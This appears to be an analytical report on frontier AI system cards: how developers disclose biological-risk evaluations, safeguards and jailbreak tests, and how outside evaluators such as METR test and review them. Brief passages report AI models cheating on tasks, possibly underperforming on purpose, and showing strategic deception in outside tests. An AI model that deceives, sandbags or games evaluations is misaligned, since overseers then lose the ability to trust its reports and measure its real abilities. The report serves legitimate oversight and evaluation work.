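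No company reported a new human uplift trial for the model the institute examined, although three had relevant earlier trials. Anthropic ran two for Opus 4.6. One tested whether AI can stand in for an "expert creative biologist". In the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. OpenAI last mentioned a randomised trial in its GPT-5 card. Google mentions a trial with novices in its framework report. Panoplia Laboratories ran that trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided some of the funding.

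Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.7 for biological risk through expert probing, long tasks and automated tests. It names uplift trials as part of its general process for assessing that risk, so a reader who searches for the term could wrongly conclude that this model underwent one.

Anthropic has since used exercises that resemble trials but aren't, such as the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimates how new its ideas are. These results are useful evidence of the model's weaknesses, but measuring how much the model added would require a comparable group of people doing the same work without it.

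Cost is probably one reason for the missing trials, and the rules don't require them. The EU's code of practice lists uplift studies as one example of a suitable method, alongside question sets, simulations and several others, so a company can follow the code without running one.

The last row of the table shows whether the test results apply to the model that people can use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the version they had tested. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and described the changes. Any further training could alter a model's behaviour, so readers have to judge whether those changes were large enough to matter.

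Even then, a test can use the released model with different protections. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, and it labels each test as using Fable or Mythos. But the card isn't quite consistent about Mythos's safeguards. The executive summary says Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards than Fable in some areas, while the introduction to the tests says it has none.

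### Data, computing power, size and energy

Cards say much less about how developers built the model. All five American companies publish something about one of these subjects, but no two disclose quite the same things.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish some information about their training data, but most describe it only in broad categories. Anthropic also gives Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, along with their size, architecture and training methods. That is fair if disclosure means giving enough detail to be useful.

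xAI is the most open of the five about size, with its rough figure for the Grok 4.6 family. Google names the type of chip that it used to train Gemini 3 Pro, but not how many chips or for how long. A developer that lets people download a model can't keep its size secret in any case, since anyone with the files can count the parameters.

Meta's Llama 4 card includes an estimate of carbon emissions, but the Muse Spark report has no section for one, and the Fable 5.1 card has no heading for energy. The cards also have gaps in their coverage of other wider effects on society.

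### What an empty cell can mean

A missing result may mean that the developer didn't run the test, or that results exist but the developer hasn't published them, as with Google and the Panoplia trial. Few developers say outright that they didn't run a test, though Anthropic did say that it ran no tests with human participants on Haiku 5.5.

Sometimes the missing material is in another document. The institute filled in much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's column from the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, because the newer card refers readers to it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has almost 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which anyone who collected only system cards would miss. Developers may also leave material for a later document. OpenAI described Astra's hacking abilities before the release but left the details of its safety and alignment tests for the system card.

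Finally, the subject may be outside the developer's safety framework. This matters more now that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring a large developer, when it deploys a new frontier model, to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments that its own framework calls for. A developer that never included a risk in its framework, or removed it, may therefore have nothing to summarise for that risk.

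OpenAI's empty cell for manipulation is a good test of these explanations. An earlier document does exist, since OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 "Medium" for persuasion in 2024. But a rating of o1 is weak evidence about GPT-5.5 or Astra, and OpenAI usually says when an older card still applies. In its August update to GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it had implemented the same safeguards that the July card describes. The institute found no mention of manipulation in the GPT-5.5 card.

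OpenAI's framework is a much better explanation, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it said it had published the framework long before models had such advanced biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It didn't mention persuasion, although the original framework had covered it.

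That explains the missing verdict but not the missing test, because companies often test for things their frameworks leave out. The institute recorded the framework decision on manipulation as "Not applicable" for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic still ran its two influence-campaign tests. OpenAI likewise tests health advice, which isn't a tracked category in its framework.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has stopped testing for manipulation or still tests without publishing the results. It had a way of rating persuasion in 2024, so it could presumably do so again. It also regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted, but those reports cover what people tried to do, which may be much less than what a model makes possible. My best guess is that OpenAI no longer tests routinely, but nothing in the card rules out the alternative, and OpenAI could resolve the question by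 adding a sentence on whether it still tests.

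## Does a card show the evidence for its risk verdict?

All five American companies test for biological weapons risk, but they differ in how much they publish about how the test results led to the threshold verdict. Their reporting falls into roughly four levels.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | A statement that the model does or doesn't reach a threshold | Whether the developer has taken a position, and whether it later changes |
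| Verdict with a summary | The verdict, the kinds of test, and the results described in words | Whether the tests suit the risk, but not how well the model did |
| Results with baselines | Scores, next to those of human experts or other models | How the model compares, and whether the verdict is plausible |
| Results with a rule | Scores, and a rule for which scores lead to which verdict | Whether the verdict follows from the scores |

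*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's verdict on Llama 3.1: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers can hold Meta to that claim, but it gives them no evidence to examine.

To interpret a score of 50% on a virology test, readers need a baseline, such as the median expert's score of 22%. They also need details of the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to see which details developers include. Even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat the tests, since developers often use private questions or unreleased versions of a model.

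A complete rule specifies which scores lead to a verdict and what action follows from it. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) concentrates on the action and regards a threshold without consequences as merely descriptive. Developers usually publish the action. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. Developers much less often publish which scores lead to a verdict.

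### Biological weapons in five documents

The table applies the four levels to five models. The verdict in Anthropic's row comes from a later card, and Google's row includes the companion report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Threshold | Results published | Verdict | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | CB-1: significant help with known weapons. CB-2: help with new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Expert probing, long tasks, automated tests | CB-1 but not CB-2, going by its successor Opus 5 | Results with baselines, partly other Claude models |
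| GPT-5.5 | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Seven tests, most with an expert baseline or a cut-off | Treated as High | Results with baselines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | No scores in the card; three benchmarks for Gemini 3 Pro in the companion report | Not reached | Verdict with a summary |
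| Muse Spark | High: could contribute substantially to any listed attack scenario | Knowledge tests, laboratory troubleshooting, 44 tasks based on real attacks | High before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Results with baselines, close to a rule |
| Grok 4.1 | None in the card | Six biology tests with human baselines | None | Results with baselines, but no verdict |

Anthropic and Meta both use the names CB-1 and CB-2, but with different thresholds. Meta's CB-2 covers high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones, and its CB-3 covers new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 is therefore closest to Meta's CB-3. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* postpones a full assessment of CB-3 until the company releases a model in a way that calls for one.

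Meta also ran several biology tests on its rivals' models, so its report contains scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro that Google left out of its own card.

| Test (score in %) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
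| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| Computational biology tasks | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Developer's own verdict, before safeguards | High | High | Not reached |

Gemini did better than Muse Spark on three of the five tests, yet Meta concluded that its model was high-risk and Google concluded that Gemini had not reached the threshold. Both could be right, because Google DeepMind requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, and a model could know a lot of biology without meeting that requirement. But the scores can't account for the different verdicts, so the difference must come from how each company interprets them.

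Google DeepMind explains its verdict only briefly in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, saying that the model's instructions are not new or complete enough at critical stages. The review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* objects that Google ran the tests but gave only a quick summary. The companion report describes the method for Gemini 3 Pro. Experts divided attack scenarios into stages, wrote down what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone, and tried to get more out of the model. They found that the model mostly saved time. Google combined this with other tests in a "holistic, expert-led decision". If Google can't rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it applies safeguards as if the model had.

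Meta comes closest to a rule for turning scores into a verdict. Meta and outside specialists wrote 15 chemical, 16 biological and 13 operational tasks, each based on an obstacle that might otherwise stop an attacker. An answer that earned at least 50% of the available points counted as "possibly enabling", and one that earned at least 70% as "likely enabling". Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 chemical, 8 biological and 12 operational tasks. (The report's text gives the biological share as 53%, but its chart shows 8 of 16, or 50%.) Meta then concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. It didn't specify how many tasks a model must pass to count as high-risk, so readers can't tell whether the verdict would have been different if Muse Spark had passed 20 of the 44 tasks instead of 30.

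Meta disclosed several weaknesses in this evidence. Experts disagreed about which mistakes were critical failures, so Meta left critical failures out of the scoring. It used one of the open-weight models in the comparison to grade all the answers, including that model's own. That model passed nine of the biological tasks, one more than Muse Spark.

xAI did the reverse of Google, publishing scores without a verdict. Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the text questions of a virology test, where human experts scored 22%, but only 34% on interpreting scientific figures, where they scored 77%. xAI adds that these human baselines probably underestimate specialists who know a particular subject well. It responded to the results with filters for dangerous questions, but did not state whether the model had crossed any threshold. Three months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) had called biology the area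 of highest concern. Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 on most of the same tests, but its card doesn't repeat the warning.

Anthropic also judges its larger Claude models by comparing them with one another. It concluded that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and therefore gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. A reader who wants to check such a verdict has to find the stronger model's card and judge the evidence there.

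### What one score can settle

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is one of the better tests for showing what a score can establish. It has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. The scientists who wrote it had used the procedures themselves, and changed any that came from publications. Each question introduces a mistake into a procedure and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile score of 12 other experts, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold".

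A model that scores well above 36.4% can diagnose written laboratory problems better than most of those experts. It probably didn't memorise the answers, because the procedures aren't online. That is a real finding, but a score near the threshold settles much less. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.364 and n = 156, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so a model that scored 40% would not be clearly above the threshold. The true uncertainty is larger because three questions share each procedure and only two or three of the 12 experts can have scored above the 80th percentile.

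Even a very high score wouldn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. In the test, an expert has already noticed the failure and described it accurately. A novice might not notice it, or might lack the skill to carry out the correction. The test also doesn't cover how someone would get materials, or whether the released product would answer. OpenAI plots the models' scores in a chart but doesn't explain in the text how they affected its verdict.

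The choice of baseline can also decide whether a model seems better than experts. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the median expert on virology questions, but on two other tests OpenAI compared it with a consensus score from experts, and it scored lower. The stronger GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on one of those two tests, just above the consensus score of 80%.

Low scores can mislead too. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, where one candidate in each group of five was right but the model wasn't told so, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.4% of problems, far below OpenAI's 50% threshold for concern. If a problem counts as solved when any of four attempts is right, which is the usual meaning of the "pass@4" measure OpenAI used, then someone who picked one protein at random each time would succeed on

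1 − (4/5)⁴ ≈ 59%

of them. Random guessing would therefore pass the threshold, provided the guesser knew to pick only one. GPT-5.5's score may say more about its not knowing how many proteins to pick than about its grasp of biochemistry.

### The argument that the reports don't support their claims

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their conclusions about dangerous capabilities. The argument has four premises:

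1. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say their models are safe because dangerous-capability evaluations show that the models aren't capable enough to be very dangerous.
2. Many of the published results are strong, especially in biology and cybersecurity.
3. The companies don't explain why such results indicate safety, or what results would change their minds.
4. The tests underestimate the models, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

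For the second premise, Stein-Perlman pointed to OpenAI's o3. The model scored close to the maximum on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI also didn't explain how it got from those scores to that conclusion, which supports the third premise. Google published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its verdict depended on.

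The evidence for the fourth premise is about elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of the machine-learning test RE-Bench, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it allowed for several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking bad examples because companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison.

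The argument depends most on its third premise. If a company had explained why a strong score was compatible with safety, readers could have judged its explanation. One possible explanation is that test questions are short and self-contained, whereas a real weapons project takes months and requires remembering what has already failed. A commenter defended the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds. The defence is reasonable, but Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to publish this kind of reasoning themselves.

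Stein-Perlman accepted that Google's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest safety, but the argument shows that readers had to trust the companies' conclusions on most other points. It doesn't show that any of the models were dangerous. By 2026, OpenAI had added cut-offs to several of its biology tests, which partly answers the third premise, while Google had cut the number of biology and chemistry results it reported from six in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to none in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

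### When the case depends on safeguards

The companies were already changing their conclusions when Stein-Perlman wrote. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make such weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections. Within a few months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

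This removed much of the conflict between high scores and reassuring verdicts. A company that already assumes its model is dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, but it doesn't have to explain away a strong biology result. In a follow-up, Stein-Perlman divided this into two tasks, preventing people from misusing the model through the company's service and preventing theft of the model itself. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence on misuse, though not a complete case. Google had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI hadn't explained what its filters were. On theft, Stein-Perlman found the companies' assurances either doubtful or too weak for the danger.

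Bowen and colleagues explain why a reader needs results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or got past its protections, while tests with them show how likely the product is to help with a harmful request. They measured both for four models, using questions about dangerous chemistry and then realistic harmful requests based on those questions.

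| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged by the knowledge test alone, GPT-4o and o1 would look equally risky, although GPT-4o was much more willing to help. o1 would look about as safe as Gemini if only refusals were tested, although a stolen copy of o1 would be more useful to an attacker. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the ordinary models to answer. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to what the models could do without safeguards.

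For Muse Spark, Meta reports that the Meta AI assistant, with safeguards in place, refused 98% of 501 dangerous biology requests, compared with 74.7% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The refusal rate was lower, at 86.7%, on 63 virology questions that specialists thought a model should refuse.

Meta also tried five standard jailbreaks on the biology requests, and the assistant still refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of them. But these jailbreaks were fixed templates, and a determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal. Meta says it plans to look into adaptive attacks. To accept the risk, it requires "substantial" refusal of fixed attacks but gives no figure, so the safeguard verdict, like the capability verdict, lacks a clear rule.

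OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has the opposite balance. It spends about seven pages on what the model can do in biology, though OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as High. It spends four short paragraphs on testing the biological safeguards, which justify the release. Experts jailbroke the model itself, and OpenAI reports that the final system blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found. The card doesn't give the number of experts, how long they spent or how many attacks they tried. The GPT-5 card describes the design of the safeguards, but readers would need the missing figures to judge how hard anyone had tried to break the version protecting GPT-5.5.

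OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on what a model can't do when they conclude that it falls below a higher risk threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology but not Critical, and Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Stein-Perlman's question about what result would change the company's mind therefore applies to these verdicts as well.

### Verdicts by judgement

Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research is a judgement about the company's own work, because test scores can no longer settle it. The higher threshold is a model that can replace whole groups of leading researchers or greatly speed up their work. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 in this area but "not close to substituting" for its research staff. It reached its verdict on Opus 4.7 in the same way.

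Most dangerous-capability evaluations test something that is necessary for a harmful task but not sufficient to complete it. Google DeepMind describes its multiple-choice questions on weapons this way. Failing such a test is evidence that a model can't do the whole task, but passing leaves open whether it can. A set of tests can therefore support a verdict of "not dangerous" only while models are still failing some of them.

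Models are failing fewer tests of biological risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests. Models are also improving on harder tests. SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 before its release and found that the model outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's question sets, though results on longer tasks were less conclusive.

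OpenAI still has some tests of AI research that its models fail. In the GPT-5.5 card, it sets the High threshold at the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. The best score it reports on 20 problems that had delayed its own staff is 5.8%, from the older GPT-5.3-Codex. A result that low is good evidence that the models can't yet replace such an engineer. However, the section with this evidence gives a conclusion about GPT-5.4 Thinking, apparently because OpenAI reused earlier text. The verdict on GPT-5.5 appears 13 pages before it.

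Outsiders can't check a verdict based on judgement, because they don't know whom the company asked, what those people had seen the model do, or whether anyone disagreed. Employees also have an interest in the answer, because a verdict that the model has crossed a threshold could mean delay or expensive safeguards. A test score avoids these problems if the developer describes the test properly.

Companies have good reasons to use judgement. A test that every model passes gives no guidance, however easy it is to check, and the researchers who work with a model every day may be the best available judges of whether it could replace them. Some of the evidence is also confidential, or hazardous to publish. But these reasons don't explain why readers learn so little about how a company reached its judgement. Anthropic could disclose more without helping anyone build a weapon. It could state how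 many researchers it asked, what question it put to them and how many thought the model could do their job. It could also describe in advance what it would expect to see if a model had crossed the threshold.

Samadi's framework scores the quality of a document separately from confidence in its evidence, and gives partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains what it removed and why. By that standard, a clearly explained risk verdict can score high for documentation, but confidence in it stays low until someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

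## What do system cards say about testing by outsiders?

Outsiders can contribute to a system card by running their own tests on the model (external testing) or by checking the company's tests and the conclusions it drew from them (independent review). SecureBio did external testing when it put its biology questions to GPT-5.5 before release. An independent reviewer would have checked whether OpenAI's own biology tests were sound and whether the results justified treating the model as High but not Critical.

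External testing is fairly common among the leading developers, and California law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Independent review is much rarer. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of it for any of the nine flagship models. Its reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind "no formal audit".

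That assessment was slightly harsh on Anthropic, because the non-profit evaluator METR had already reviewed three of the company's risk reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March, and a review of the section on automated research in another risk report came out in May. However, none of the three reviews covered a system card, and the May review went no further than Claude Opus 4.6, while the institute was grading Opus 4.7.

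METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, so independent reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are now fairly regular, though they still don't cover its system cards. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. In these assessments, METR forms its own view of the risk, which is useful but doesn't necessarily tell readers whether the developer's published argument is sound.

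### Who tests, and on what terms

The companies differ in how openly they name their testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Google withheld its testers' names in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outside companies ran many of the tests in xAI's Grok 4.6 card, but those tests measured the model's usefulness, so they help little in judging its risks.

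What outside testers can access matters as much as who they are. In 2023, ARC could neither fine-tune GPT-4 nor test the final version. By August 2025, METR could have an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. A tester who sees only a model's final answers would find it much harder to tell a weak model from one that is hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR (2025) also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November.

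Outside testers usually have little time. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. Testing can also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from doing damage inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may do no better.

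The institute considers testers less independent because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer them compensation. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it accepts free tokens, which users normally pay for when running a model. METR can afford to work unpaid because donors support it. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. A smaller group might have to choose between accepting a developer's money and not testing. Even METR depends on developers for access, which a company could withdraw after an unwelcome report.

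Control over the published text varies most. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in the institute's survey that they make the final decision on what their own documents include. A tester may still be able to publish separately. The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed considerably within one autumn.

| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | The model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview | Could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
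| Review of the August risk report's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

The October review had the harshest written terms, but Anthropic interfered with it the least. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. They had seen much less confidential material than the November team, so Anthropic had less to remove.

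### Three forms of reporting

Some testers publish their own reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on work with several companies. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. In a report like this, the tester chooses the questions, emphasis and conclusions. Readers still don't see everything METR saw, because the companies could withdraw partway through or redact non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

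A second form is a text in the card that both parties have agreed on, such as the summary that METR (2026) wrote for Mythos 5.1 and also published on its website with a note on the terms. Readers can be confident that METR endorses every sentence, but they can't see what Anthropic changed or whether METR's draft was more critical.

The agreed text still describes the evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which no public model had solved before. Mythos 5 did so well that METR could not use them to establish an upper limit on its abilities. But METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

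For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests, though the card's readers might assume that an outside evaluation consists mostly of outside tests. As models become too capable for those tests, evaluators depend more on the developer's data, and external testing becomes more like independent review.

The third form is the developer's own summary of what outsiders found. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google included the outside testers' finding of strategic deception in limited circumstances in its framework report but left it out of the shorter model card. The card's entry on misalignment gives only the number of stealth and situational awareness tests that the model passed, which shows what the model was able to do rather than what the testers found it tended to do. A reader of the card would therefore not learn that anyone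 had observed deception.

Because Google didn't name these testers, readers can't look for a fuller account or judge their expertise. They also can't tell whether Google chose the most important finding or the mildest one. A summary that names the testers is better because they could object publicly if the developer misrepresented them.

### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

The clearest case of outsiders correcting a developer concerns how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for such a speed-up, and its tests look for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

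METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

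The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would probably have inferred a comfortable margin below the threshold, when the company thought its models might already be above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

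METR published that review on 5 November with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

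Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rate at which new models raised that score before and after October 2025:

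speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---:|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also provides little information about open-ended research, where answers are harder to grade.

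METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

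Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's system cards that autumn estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic raised the estimate to 1.9 partly because of data on newer internal models. System cards describe released models, so even an accurate card can lag behind what a developer knows about its own progress.

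Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

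Mowshowitz thinks the report implies that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

In May, METR (2026) had found a more basic problem when it reviewed the February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. External testing alone would have supported the conclusion without revealing that Anthropic's argument for it was weak.

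### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes making outside checks routine. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own policies.

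The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It would examine risks from deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors could interview staff and inspect training processes and records of decisions. They would disclose financial ties to the developer and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

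Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to level 2, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

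A label of this kind would help readers of system cards, because a card could describe two different kinds of work as "independent review by METR". METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, while its November assessment drew on months of access to internal data. The November assessment has some features of level 2, although it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

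A practical objection to auditing every release is the time it takes. METR's November assessment took 11 weeks, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seven weeks after Opus 5.5. An 11-week audit of every release would either delay models or finish too late to matter. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing slow-changing matters, such as governance, at intervals, and adding shorter reviews after major releases or incidents. Automated monitoring would cover the rest, and a finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. This seems workable for a new version of a familiar model, but a model with unexpected abilities might still need weeks of study before anyone uses it.

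Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The proposal would let some auditors see sensitive material on the company's premises under strict agreements. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Anthropic has begun to offer that sort of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators have company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic can still require redactions. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

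There are also few qualified testers. METR alone has worked with five of the largest American developers, and a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would probably benefit from the demand for testing that the proposal would create. They are also among the few people who know how to do this work.

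Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. An AI auditor would often have to decide what the rules should be, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against established ones.

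Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this, since their auditors could set their own criteria instead of accepting the developer's. But if an auditor sets the criteria and can't publish the evidence, readers have to trust the auditor in the same way they had to trust the developer. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can argue about what it means and develop better standards.

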